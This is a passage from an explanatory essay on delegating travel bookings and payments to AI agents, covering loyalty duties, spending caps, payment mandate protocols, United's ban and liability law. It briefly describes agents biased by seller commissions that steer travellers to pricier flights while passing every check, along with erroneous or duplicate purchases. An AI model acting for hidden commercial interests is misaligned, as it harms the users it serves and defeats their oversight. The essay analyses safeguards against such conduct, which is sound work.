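Disclosure is the least demanding remedy. American rules already require clear disclosure of advertising, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires each advertisement to show that it is one, who is behind it and why the user is seeing it. These rules depend on a person seeing the label. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose attaching a standard set of facts to every paid item in a tool's results, so that the traveller's app can display them whatever the model writes. Operators would still have to declare their payments honestly. If the traveller has told the agent to book without asking her, nobody reads the label before the agent pays. Even if she reads it, a "sponsored" label doesn't show whether a similar flight is cheaper.

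A duty of loyalty would govern what the agent does as well as what it reveals. Trustees and lawyers owe this duty, called a fiduciary duty, to the people they act for. The law generally forbids a person's agent from taking secret commissions, though human travel agents have long taken commissions openly. An issue brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, proposes requiring companies that offer AI agents to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task, free from undisclosed conflicts. This would require action by standards bodies, federal regulators and Congress. A company might satisfy the requirement about undisclosed conflicts with a sentence in its terms of service. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* accepts disclosure as an alternative to loyalty, provided users understand when an agent is working for a corporation.

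Companies may reply that nobody understands language models well enough to guarantee their loyalty. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that this would be a reason not to deploy the agents, rather than a reason not to regulate them. That is a persuasive response to the companies' objection, but loyalty is also hard to define when no trip is clearly best. A regulator can't easily say whether a loyal agent would book the Boston traveller a $580 flight with a stop or a $900 nonstop.

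An auditor could check whether payment changes the recommendation by giving the agent the same request and the same flights with and without a commission, and repeating this enough times to separate a bias from random variation. Li and colleagues compared their marketplaces in this way. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* describes another study, in which Wadi and Ma varied the party to whom a shopping agent was delegated. The audit wouldn't detect every kind of disloyalty, since an agent that is careless with everyone's money would pass.

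If the traveller pays for the agent, the developer has a reason to please her, an argument Altman has made for ChatGPT. However, OpenAI shows advertisements on its $8-a-month plan, so a subscription doesn't guarantee that the user is the only customer. At $20 a month, someone who takes two trips a year would pay $120 a trip, which is worthwhile for travel alone only if a free agent's bias would cost her more than that. Those who can't afford a subscription would be left with the agent that sellers pay for. And a subscription doesn't change the rankings on the booking sites that the agent reads.

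An independent price comparison could expose an inflated price, whoever caused it. Maier and colleagues expect comparison services to limit how much a biased agent can overcharge, as Kayak and Skyscanner did for airfares. But comparison sites commonly earn money from the sellers they list, and a second AI agent may read the same skewed page as the first. The confirmation screen can't replace an independent comparison, because a biased agent could fill the line for "best option left out" with a flight that makes its own choice look good. The traveller can check the price on another site before she approves a booking. This takes a few minutes for one expensive flight, but checking every part of a trip would repeat much of the work she had delegated.

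## How can a traveller limit an agent's authority and prove what was allowed?

A traveller can limit what her agent may spend even if she can't tell whether it is biased. She doesn't need to know why it might overspend, and a card company can enforce the limit without understanding the trip.

### Why a cap helps

Economists have studied such limits since the 1970s. In *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Bengt Holmström considered a person who hands a decision to someone who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. She can't pay extra for good decisions, so she can only choose which decisions to permit.

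Suppose the right amount for the London traveller to spend on a trip is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. Her agent can identify the right amount but is biased towards spending £100 more, perhaps because its owner earns commission. With no restrictions, it spends £400 when £300 would be right. Her loss is the square of the error, so a £200 error is four times as bad as a £100 error.

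If she sets a cap, the agent still spends £100 more than the right amount when the cap allows it, and otherwise spends the full cap. With a £900 cap, it spends the full cap whenever the right amount is above £800, and in those cases the right amount averages £900, equal to the cap. With a £950 cap, the right amount averages £925 when the agent spends the full cap, so she would gain by lowering the cap. With an £850 cap, that average is £875, so she would gain by raising it.

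| Rule | Expected loss | Equivalent to always being wrong by |
|---|---|---|
| She spends £500 whatever happens | 83,333 | £289 |
| She asks the agent's advice, then decides | 30,833 | £176 |
| The agent has a free hand | 10,000 | £100 |
| Free hand up to £800 | 10,000 | £100 |
| Free hand up to £850 | 8,958 | £95 |
| Free hand up to £900 | 8,667 | £93 |
| Free hand up to £950 | 8,875 | £94 |

Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano worked out the best rule for problems of this form in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991). Here, the £900 cap does at least as well as any more elaborate list of permitted amounts. But it reduces the expected loss by only 13%, because it changes nothing when the right spend is below £800. A cap of £800 is no better than having none, since she loses as much from the trips it spoils as she gains from the overspending it prevents.

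A cap helps much more against blunders. Suppose that on one trip in 50 the agent misreads a page and tries to spend £3,000. Without a cap, the expected loss rises from 10,000 to about 136,000, but with the £900 cap it rises only to about 13,000.

The row on advice is based on Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), which compares handing a decision to a better-informed party with asking that party for advice and then deciding yourself. If the traveller believed every figure the agent gave her, it would name one £100 too high. If she discounted its figures, it would exaggerate more. In this example, the agent can credibly tell her only whether the right spend is above or below £300, so she spends £650 or £150. Dessein found that handing over the decision is better as long as the agent's bias is small compared with her own uncertainty.

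That argument assumes that the agent adapts its advice to how she will use it. A program with a fixed bias might always overstate by £100, and if she knew this, she could subtract £100 and get the right answer. An audit that compared the program's choices with and without commissions could help her estimate the bias.

An agent with a larger bias should have less freedom. If it favoured spending £300 too much, the best cap would be £700, and if the bias were £500 or more, the traveller would do best to fix the spend at £500 herself. The agent should also have less freedom if she already knows roughly how much to spend. When the right spend must lie between £400 and £600, even a £100 bias cancels out the value of what the agent knows.

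### Writing a mandate

A mandate records such limits so that other people's software can check them. The Boston traveller has $1,400 for her Lisbon trip and expects to pay about $650 for a room. If she wants the agent to buy the flight without asking her again, her mandate might look like this:

| Field | Her terms | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Boston to Lisbon and back, with at most one stop each way | The agent flies her from New York to save $60 |
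| Dates | Leave on Monday 10 May and land in Boston by midnight on Sunday 16 May | It books the wrong week |
| Cap | $700, including taxes and fees | It buys a $900 nonstop flight and leaves too little for a room |
| Fare conditions | She can change the ticket for $100 or less | It buys the cheapest ticket, which she can't change |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. on Friday 12 March | It buys in April, after she has dropped the plan |
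| Number of purchases | One ticket, for her | It buys a second ticket after an unclear error message |

Once the agent has found a particular ticket, each of these terms can be checked with a yes or no, unlike many of the things people ask a human travel agent for.

| What she says | A checkable version | What the checkable version misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Not too early" | Departs after 8 a.m. | She would have taken the 7:50 to save $200 |
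| "A decent hotel" | Rated at least 8.5 out of 10 | There is a nightclub next door |
| "Somewhere central" | Within a kilometre of Rossio square | The last 300 metres are a steep climb |
| "Nonstop, if it's worth it" | Nonstop, if it costs less than $300 extra | Whoever checks the purchase sees one fare, not the alternative |
| "A relaxing week" | None | Everything |

The nonstop example fails even though the traveller has stated her wish exactly. A card network can check an $850 ticket against a $900 cap, but it can't check whether a one-stop flight was on sale for $500. The same problem affects "the cheapest flight" and any other instruction that compares the chosen option with the rest. She can set a fixed cap instead, but then the agent may reject a good nonstop flight on a day when all fares are high.

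### How payment systems check a purchase

A language model can misread limits that are written only in the agent's instructions, so payment companies are building checks that run outside the agent. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 on a live flight purchase that used such checks. The companies involved were Booked AI, which makes the travel agent; Travelport, which connects travel sellers to airlines; Basis Theory, which stores card details; and Mastercard.

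The agent found a live offer from a major international airline through Travelport, and the customer confirmed the flight and fare in the conversation. The agent then paid with a token that stands in for a card number. A payment company can restrict or cancel the token without replacing the card. Basis Theory kept the real number in its vault, so the agent never saw it and couldn't leak it.

Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's system for recording what a customer has authorised, uses digital signatures to link the approval to the payment. The customer's device holds a secret key and uses it to compute a signature from the exact terms on the screen. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed even one digit of the fare. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in, the customer must also complete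 a biometric step, such as a fingerprint, before the agent can buy.

The last protection was a check that the payment matched the approved terms. If it hadn't, the payment would have failed. It matched, so the airline took the money as the merchant, and the airline's and Travelport's systems issued the ticket.

This purchase showed that the parts can work together on existing airline and card systems. But it was one booking, described by companies that sell those parts, and The Paypers mentions no attempt to test the check with a mismatched payment. Travelport gave no date for offering the service commercially, according to Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*.

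Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) divides the record into two mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the card companies what the agent may pay. The seller signs the checkout, including the price, and both mandates refer to that checkout by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so an agent can't get approval for one flight and use it to pay for another.

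AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker. It requires the seller to check the purchase and the company that supplies the card credential to check the payment, both using ordinary code rather than a language model. The screen where the traveller gives her consent can't depend on a language model either.

Dividing the record also helps protect privacy. The spending cap belongs in the Payment Mandate, and the agent must show each company only the terms it needs to check. A hotel that charges $150 a night therefore doesn't need to learn that a guest would pay $200.

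However, AP2 lets one company play several or all of these roles. If the agent's developer also runs the consent screen and supplies the card credential, much of the checking consists of the developer checking its own work.

### Approving now or authorising in advance

Both systems let a traveller either confirm a finished purchase or delegate the purchase within limits. The lifetimes in this table come from Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026).

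| | Approved on the spot | Authorised in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What she signs | The exact purchase and price | The limits |
| Who chooses the flight | She does | The agent does |
| How long her signature lasts | About 15 minutes | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Who signs the final purchase | She does | The agent, with a signature that lasts about five minutes |
| What the check compares | The payment with the purchase she approved | The payment with her limits |

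Suppose the Boston traveller wants her agent to buy a flight as soon as the fare falls below $700. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to first tell her what it thinks she wants it to buy. If she agrees, she proves her identity and signs "open" mandates, which contain her limits and the agent's public key. Because the mandates include this key, a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's secret key.

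When the agent finds a flight for $580, it writes "closed" mandates for that exact purchase, signs them with its own key and sends them with hers. The seller and the card companies then check that the purchase falls within her limits. If her request is too vague for the seller to be sure what she wants, the seller can require her to come back and confirm.

AP2's designers recommend that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and Mastercard's draft sets a limit of 30 days. Under that limit, a traveller who starts watching fares in January for a trip in May would have to renew her permission several times. Renewing is a small nuisance, but it gives her a regular chance to notice that her plans have changed.

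AP2 also forbids an agent to use one permission twice. After the agent submits an open mandate, it must not submit another unless it receives a signed receipt showing that the earlier one was unsuccessful. If a retry caused Muse's double booking in Santa Monica, this rule might have prevented it, because a missing confirmation page doesn't count as such a receipt. But the rule binds only the agent, so a faulty agent could break it unless a seller or card company also tracked which mandates had already been used to pay for something.

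The November flight was approved on the spot, and any further purchase would have needed a new approval. The purchase therefore provides no evidence about how well the checks work when nobody looks at the ticket first.

### Which travel terms the checks cover

These systems are better at enforcing a price than a date. In Mastercard's draft, software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant, but details such as a product's name, brand, colour and size are only descriptive. If "home by Sunday the 16th" were also only descriptive, the software would accept a $580 ticket for the wrong Sunday from a permitted airline.

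AP2 has a similar gap. Its payment terms include an amount range, a total budget, permitted payees and conditions for using the mandate more than once. The Boston traveller could authorise two purchases with a total budget of $1,400, but the agent could still spend $1,100 on the flight and leave $300 for the room. For the purchase itself, AP2 defines only two constraints, one on the sellers and one on the items. It has none for a latest return date or a refund condition. She might get round this by listing particular flights as the permitted items, but the agent would have to find those flights before she signed.

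Developers can add constraints to AP2 if they give each one a unique name, specify the data it uses and explain how to evaluate it. A "latest arrival" constraint would be easy to define, but it would protect travellers only if the airlines and booking sites that receive the mandate also adopted it. Until then, the agent has to enforce the date itself.

### What a valid record can't prove

Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, promised in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that Verifiable Intent would link a cardholder's identity, her instructions and the resulting purchase in one record. That record would help settle whether the cardholder authorised a payment, but it wouldn't show whether the trip suited her.

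The main reason is that an agent can misread the traveller before the record begins. Under AP2, the agent works out what she wants and then writes the mandate, but the specification doesn't cover how it works this out. Suppose it wrongly infers that she can leave work on Monday, and she signs without noticing. The airline then has valid proof that she authorised a Monday flight, which makes it harder for her to argue that the agent misunderstood her. That proof doesn't settle who should pay for the ticket, and both specifications leave disputes to others.

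If the traveller authorised the purchase in advance, the record proves that the ticket fell within her limits, but not that it was the best choice. An agent that chose flights for their commission could buy a $690 flight when a similar one cost $580, and still pass every check.

The record is also only as reliable as the screen where the traveller gave her consent. In one version of AP2, the party checking a mandate trusts the issuer of the traveller's credential to ensure that the screen creates mandates only after she agrees. In another, the checker relies on a list of trusted agent companies, so the evidence that she approved a purchase depends partly on trusting the company whose agent made it.

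A payment check also can't stop an agent from taking actions that involve no payment, such as cancelling a free room or sending a message, so a spending mandate wouldn't have kept the buyer away from Matt Robb's building.

### The risk of sharing a password

An agent's ability to cancel rooms or change flights depends on which accounts it can open. If a traveller gives it her airline password so that it can check a seat number, it may also be able to read her personal details, change her bookings and spend her frequent-flyer miles. The airline may not be able to tell her actions from the agent's. She can withdraw access by changing the password, but she can't use a password to permit one action and forbid another.

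A separate credential for the agent would be safer. It could let the agent read bookings without changing them, and the traveller could cancel it without affecting her own access. But only the airline can issue one, and some airlines don't want outside agents in their systems. United advises customers to keep passwords, card details and exact flight details away from AI agents, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026). It suggests that anyone who has already shared sensitive information change their passwords immediately.

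### United's ban

On 11 November 2026, United barred outside AI agents from its website and app unless they have its written permission. According to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*, the ban covers any software that searches, books or manages trips there with full or partial autonomy, even if a person supervises it and approves each step. A traveller can still use AI to research a trip, as long as the tool doesn't open United's site or app. United said it had not yet approved any outside agent.

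United changed its contract of carriage, the agreement that comes with every ticket, on the same day. The contract now prohibits using an AI agent to make or change a booking. It lists this alongside practices such as hidden-city ticketing, in which a passenger buys a ticket to a farther city because it is cheaper and gets off at the connection. United says it will cancel bookings that AI agents make or change without notifying the passenger first, but will honour those made before 11 November.

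The contract also covers agents that reach United through a travel agency. Muse often books flights through Duffel, according to research by the marketing firm Propellic that Colhoun cites, but Duffel's direct connection wouldn't get round the ban. A signed mandate wouldn't either, because it proves the traveller's permission, not the airline's.

United's stated reasons are security and regulation. It warned that sharing login details with an AI assistant could expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases, account changes or use of miles. It also said automated actions might break federal rules. At check-in, for example, a person has to acknowledge that her bags contain no banned items, such as explosives.

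These concerns are reasonable, but they don't justify such a broad ban. An agent that books through a travel agency may never need a United password. An agent could also book the flight and leave the traveller to acknowledge the baggage rules herself at check-in. Unintended purchases are less likely if she checks and approves each one, yet United prohibits agents from booking even with her approval. The November flight with Booked AI suggests that an airline could protect card details and require proof of approval while allowing agents to book.

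United also has commercial reasons for banning AI agents from booking flights. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said at an event in Chicago, "I don't want to create another middleman." Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that airlines pay for flight searches and that United probably wants to avoid the cost of a surge in bot searches (*United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*). He told Afar that airlines also lose chances to sell better seats and services when an agent completes the booking. Islands reported that JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines were partly worried that AI companies would eventually want payment for bookings that customers now make directly.

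Airlines have the example of hotels, many of which gave online travel agencies too much power decades ago in return for short-term sales, according to an industry executive quoted by Aviation Week. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that United had detected relatively few bookings by AI agents, so the airline seems to be acting early.

United's published documents don't explain how it detects an agent, so it is unclear how strictly it can enforce the ban. An agent that identifies itself as one may be easier to block than one that works through a customer's own browser.

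### What other airlines allow

| Airline | Policy on outside AI agents in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| United | They need written permission, and none had it |
| Southwest | Travellers can search and compare flights in ChatGPT, then buy on Southwest's website |
| Delta | Authenticated agents can complete certain bookings, and the customer is responsible for authorising them |
| American | Some agents can help with purchases, but the airline monitors automated traffic and blocks it when necessary |

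The table follows Travel Noire's account. Afar reports a stricter Delta policy, under which travellers must sign in to finish checkout with the airline. Both accounts could be right if signing in is how a traveller authenticates her agent, but they differ on whether she has to be present when the agent pays, which matters most for delegation.

Southwest's approach lets the airline appear in AI searches while keeping the sale on its own site. The traveller has to complete the checkout herself, so she cannot authorise a purchase in advance. She could ask an agent to watch Southwest's fares overnight, but it could not buy a ticket while she slept.

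Companies outside the airline industry are divided too. JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from acting in customers' accounts a month before United's ban, according to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*. Amazon has blocked Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it, The Indian Express reported.

A mandate therefore needs one more field, a list of sellers that accept the traveller's agent. Without it, the agent could buy the Boston traveller a United ticket through Newark that met her route, dates, cap and fare conditions, but United could cancel it without telling her.

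## Who bears the loss when the agent books the wrong trip?

Suppose the London traveller asks her AI agent to book a flight to Athens on Saturday 5 June and lets it pay without checking with her. It buys a £600 nonrefundable ticket for 12 June. Her request was clear, and the airline sold what the agent ordered. She could try to get her money back from the airline, her card company or the company behind the agent.

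Her chances depend partly on which country's law applies. In November 2026 the US, the EU and Britain had no law in force specifically for purchases by AI agents, according to Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for payment disputes. Courts and banks therefore have to apply older rules about human agents, electronic orders and borrowed cards. Many of the most detailed rules are American, so this section next considers what would happen to an American who made the same purchase.

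### Must she honour the ticket?

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal. English and American law recognise two main kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has asked, or what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. An agent has apparent authority when the principal's own words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal.

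A human travel agent would have had no actual authority to book 12 June. But if the traveller had told the airline that the agent handled her bookings, the airline could probably hold her to the ticket because the agent had apparent authority. She could then claim the £600 from the agent, since an agent who disobeys instructions is generally liable to the principal for the loss.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The airline can therefore treat an AI agent's booking as the traveller's own, much as if she had clicked the wrong date herself. She could recover the money from a human travel agent, but an AI agent has no money and can't be sued, so she needs a claim against a company.

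The US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket* explains that a passenger who uses a travel agency allows it to find and book flights on her behalf. A company that takes on this role and uses an AI program to carry it out may be the passenger's agent in the legal sense, so agency law could apply to the company even though it doesn't apply to the program.

### What American law says about orders from software

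The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, covers purchases by "electronic agents", which include simple ordering programs. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, which Massachusetts enacted as *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. According to the Act's official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. An American traveller therefore can't escape the contract just because she never saw the ticket.

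Part of Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake she makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gives her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must notify the other side promptly, return whatever she received and not have benefited from it. The comment limits this part to human errors. In the Athens case the traveller's own software made the mistake, so this part probably wouldn't help her.

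The traveler would have a better case if she had typed the wrong date into the airline's own assistant and it had bought the ticket immediately. The airline could prevent such a claim by first showing her a confirmation screen, which would give her a chance to correct the date but could weaken her legal position if she missed the error.

Another part of section 10, which West Virginia enacted in *Effect of change or error*, applies when both sides have agreed to use a security procedure to detect changes or errors. If only one side follows the procedure, that side can cancel the erroneous order, provided the procedure would have caught the problem. In the comment's example, a buyer orders 100 widgets, but the buyer's computer changes the order to 1,000. A signed mandate might serve as such a procedure if it included the travel date and the airline had agreed to check it.

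Otherwise, the traveller has to rely on the general law of mistake. Her case would be stronger if the airline had reason to know about the error, but an order for a flight on 12 June looks ordinary.

### What the UN's model law adds

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2024) is a newer set of rules from the United Nations' trade-law commission. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because nobody reviewed what the software did. Article 7 attributes the software's action to a person by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes the action to whoever uses the system to carry out that action, even if the result was unexpected.

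UNCITRAL's official guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. It says the responsible person is the one with the strongest link to the action, and lists factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Based on these factors, the traveller is probably responsible in the Athens case because she wanted the flight and told the agent to buy it, although the developer had more control over how the agent worked.

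Attributing the order to her doesn't settle who ultimately pays for the mistake. The Model Law leaves liability to other law and doesn't affect any claim she may have against the company that provides the agent.

Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, deals with unexpected actions. The airline couldn't rely on the agent's order if two conditions were met:

- The traveller could not reasonably have expected the order.
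- The airline knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

She might satisfy the first condition, since she would never have agreed to travel a week late. But the guide says that information about how a system works can affect what its user should expect. A developer's warning that its agent makes mistakes might count against her, although UNCITRAL recognises that users may not understand such information.

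The second condition is much harder to meet. An airline should probably be suspicious if an agent orders 30 seats for one named passenger, but it has no reason to question a single seat on 12 June. Article 8 also applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise, so an airline could try to exclude it in its terms, subject to consumer-protection law.

In 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*). Those rules aren't binding law.

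### Can she cancel?

Even if the ticket is valid, the traveller may be able to cancel it. In the United States, the federal regulation *Customer Service Plan* (eCFR) requires airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare without payment or to let the passenger cancel it without penalty. This protection lasts at least 24 hours after the reservation is made and applies only to reservations made a week or more before departure.

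The airline can choose which protection to offer. If it offers only the hold and the agent pays immediately, the passenger has no right under this rule to cancel for a refund. An agent should therefore check the airline's policy before paying, and use the hold if the airline offers nothing else.

The rule doesn't entitle anyone to a free change of date, so an American passenger would have to cancel the wrong ticket and buy another, perhaps at a higher fare. The airline has seven business days to refund a credit card, so she might have to pay for both tickets in the meantime. If she noticed the mistake after four days, she would be too late to use the rule.

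The passenger's right to cancel also depends on how the agent buys the ticket, which few travellers would guess. The US Department of Transportation says the rule doesn't cover tickets from online travel agencies or other third-party agents, although they may choose to offer something similar. When Muse buys through Duffel, which issues the ticket under its own agency licence, the passenger can't count on this protection. If Muse buys the same ticket on the airline's website, the rule should apply.

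If an airline's computer mistakenly sells a first-class ticket from New York to Dubai for $1, American rules let the airline cancel the booking. But it must refund the passenger and reimburse reasonable expenses she incurred because of the ticket, such as a nonrefundable hotel room. A passenger whose software makes a mistake has no equivalent right to cancel after the first day, even if she offers to cover the airline's costs.

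The EU's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but not from passenger transport, or from hotel rooms and car hire for specific dates. It excludes dated bookings because the seller sets aside capacity that it may be unable to resell. Britain has kept equivalent exceptions since leaving the EU. The London traveller therefore has no general right to withdraw from the Athens ticket, even a minute after the agent buys it, and has to depend on the airline's terms or goodwill.

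### Must her card company refund her?

Bank customers are used to getting their money back when a thief uses their card, but an AI agent differs from a thief because the traveller gave it access. In the United States, the rules also depend on whether she used a debit or credit card.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or other means of access to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims* quotes this exclusion. BankersOnline's *Bank obligation/liability charges under Reg E* applies it to a customer whose daughter used a card for her own legal expenses, but also to bail her boyfriend out of jail. The bank didn't have to refund the bail payment. Under the regulation's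 official interpretation, a customer who gives someone permission to make transfers is fully liable, even for transfers that go beyond that permission.

If the same rule applies to software, an American who let an agent buy a ticket for 5 June would have to pay even if the agent bought one for 12 June by mistake. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American banks, warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* goes further and states that the law presumes a transfer is authorised if the consumer supplied her credentials so that an agent could make payments.

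Whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under these rules is unsettled. If it is only a tool, the customer arguably made the payment herself. If she gave her card details to the developer, the developer might be the person whose mistakes she must pay for. Either way, she probably bears the loss in the Athens case. The uncertainty matters more if the agent finds a card number in her email and uses it without permission, because she may never have given anyone access to that card.

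Banks must also correct "incorrect" transfers, and Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that they may unwittingly end up covering mistakes by AI agents. But it would be a stretch to call the traveller's payment an incorrect transfer, because the bank sent the right amount to the right airline and only the travel date was wrong.

If a transfer qualifies as unauthorised, the bank's contract can't make the customer bear more of the loss than Regulation E allows, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. A bank therefore can't avoid the legal question of whether a transfer was unauthorised by adding a clause about AI agents to its terms.

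Credit cards give American customers somewhat more protection. *Special credit card provisions* (2014), the section of Regulation Z in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines unauthorised use as use by someone who has no actual, implied or apparent authority and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. The traveller could argue that a ticket for the wrong week is no benefit to her. But the airline received valid payment details and an ordinary order from an agent she had chosen to use. If that gives the agent apparent authority, her claim fails whether or not she can use the ticket.

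A credit-card customer can also dispute goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Mondaq suggests that this gives her more room to back out of an agent's purchase. The right to dispute would help if the airline sold the agent a ticket for 5 June and then issued one for the 12th, but it is less useful when the airline is ready to provide the flight the agent ordered.

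The London traveller faces a similar problem. Section 75 of Britain's Consumer Credit Act 1974 can make a credit-card company share liability for a seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation. A £600 ticket falls within the section's price limits, but the airline has neither broken the contract nor misled her.

Banks and payment companies haven't settled these questions among themselves. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the division of losses between the merchant, the card issuer and the agent's platform as largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond straightforward fraud. Worldpay processes payments and sells tools for detecting agents, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

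### What Air Canada's chatbot case decided

Travellers sometimes cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, as proof that companies must pay for their AI's mistakes. Jake Moffatt used the airline's website to look for a flight after a grandmother died in November 2022. The airline's chatbot said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said the opposite.

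Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the discount within a week of the first purchase. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

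Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. This required showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave wrong or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The amount appears to be C$20 too low, because the tribunal made two C$10 errors in adding the fares. The decision came about 15 months after Moffatt first asked for the money.

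The case has limited value as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it wasn't a court decision, and the law professor Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also argued that its contract protected it but didn't supply the relevant terms, so the tribunal never decided whether properly drafted terms would have defeated the claim.

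More importantly, the chatbot spoke for the airline and only gave information. The tribunal didn't consider an agent that a customer chose and authorised to buy something. The same reasoning might hurt the London traveller in a claim against her airline, since the airline could reply that she is responsible for her own software. It could help her more in a claim against the developer if the agent told her it had found a flight on 5 June and she approved the purchase because of that statement.

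### Is the developer or booking site liable?

The traveller's best claim may be against the company that caused the error, but she has to work out which one did. A single purchase through Muse, for example, can involve four companies.

| How the wrong date got onto the ticket | Most likely target for a claim | What she needs to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread "5 June" | The developer | What she asked for, and usually that the developer was careless or broke its contract |
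| The booking site labelled the flight with the wrong date | The booking site | What the page showed when the agent paid |
| The airline issued a different ticket from the one it sold | The airline | The terms of the original sale |
| She typed "12 June" by mistake | Probably nobody | In the US, she may be able to cancel if she was using the seller's own assistant and it gave her no chance to correct the date |

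A traveler should save her original request and the agent's reply, because the agent's later account may be wrong. Moffatt had a screenshot of the reply from Air Canada's chatbot, which made the misleading statement easy to prove. But a single wrong date doesn't prove that the developer was careless. She might need evidence that the agent often confused dates or that the developer had left out an ordinary check, and the developer holds most of that information.

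AB 316, a California law that took effect in January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. A customer still has to prove her case, including that the company did something wrong.

The developer's terms may limit what she can recover. The terms OpenAI published for American users in December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Under that cap, someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 and a free user at most $100, neither of which would cover the Athens ticket.

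Consumer law can override such terms. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business that supplies a service under a consumer contract to use reasonable care and skill, and the business can't exclude that duty. It can sometimes limit how much it pays, but the limit must be fair. The traveller may still have to argue about whether an AI agent is a service or digital content, since different rules apply to each.

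She may have more protection if she buys a package holiday. The EU's 2015 Package Travel Directive makes a trader that has agreed to arrange a package liable for errors made during booking, except those that are the traveller's own fault. The Athens flight alone isn't a package, but if the agent's operator sold it together with a hotel as a package, this rule could make the operator responsible for the wrong week.

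There is a good case for making developers cover clear mistakes by their agents. If an agent gets the date wrong on one in 100 bookings and each mistake wastes £600, covering every loss would cost the developer an average of £6 per booking. The developer could spread this cost across its customers and would save money by reducing the error rate, whereas a single traveller can't spread the loss or make the agent more accurate. UETA similarly places the loss on the side that could most easily have prevented it when one side skips an agreed security procedure.

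Developers might object that travellers would check bookings less carefully, or claim to have asked for 5 June when they had asked for the 12th. A record of the original request would settle many false claims. The objection about careless checking is stronger when a traveller approves a confirmation that clearly shows the wrong date, so a developer could reasonably offer full cover for purchases the agent makes without confirmation and less for those the traveller has checked.

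## Which travel tasks can be handed over safely?

Since a traveller may have to bear the loss from a wrong booking herself, she needs to know which tasks an agent can do without asking her first. Six tests help to pick them out:

- She can reverse the result.
- There is a limit to what she can lose.
- Someone can check the result against a stated rule.
- She has stated the preference that matters, or there is good evidence of it.
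- Nobody else has to consent.
- The law doesn't require her to act in person.

### What each test protects against

A traveller who can reverse an action is protected even from mistakes that nobody foresaw. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that irreversible tasks, such as sending an email, need stricter controls than reversible ones, such as drafting it. In travel, actions can often be reversed only until a deadline. The Boston traveller can cancel her Lisbon room free of charge until Saturday 8 May, but not from the 9th onwards.

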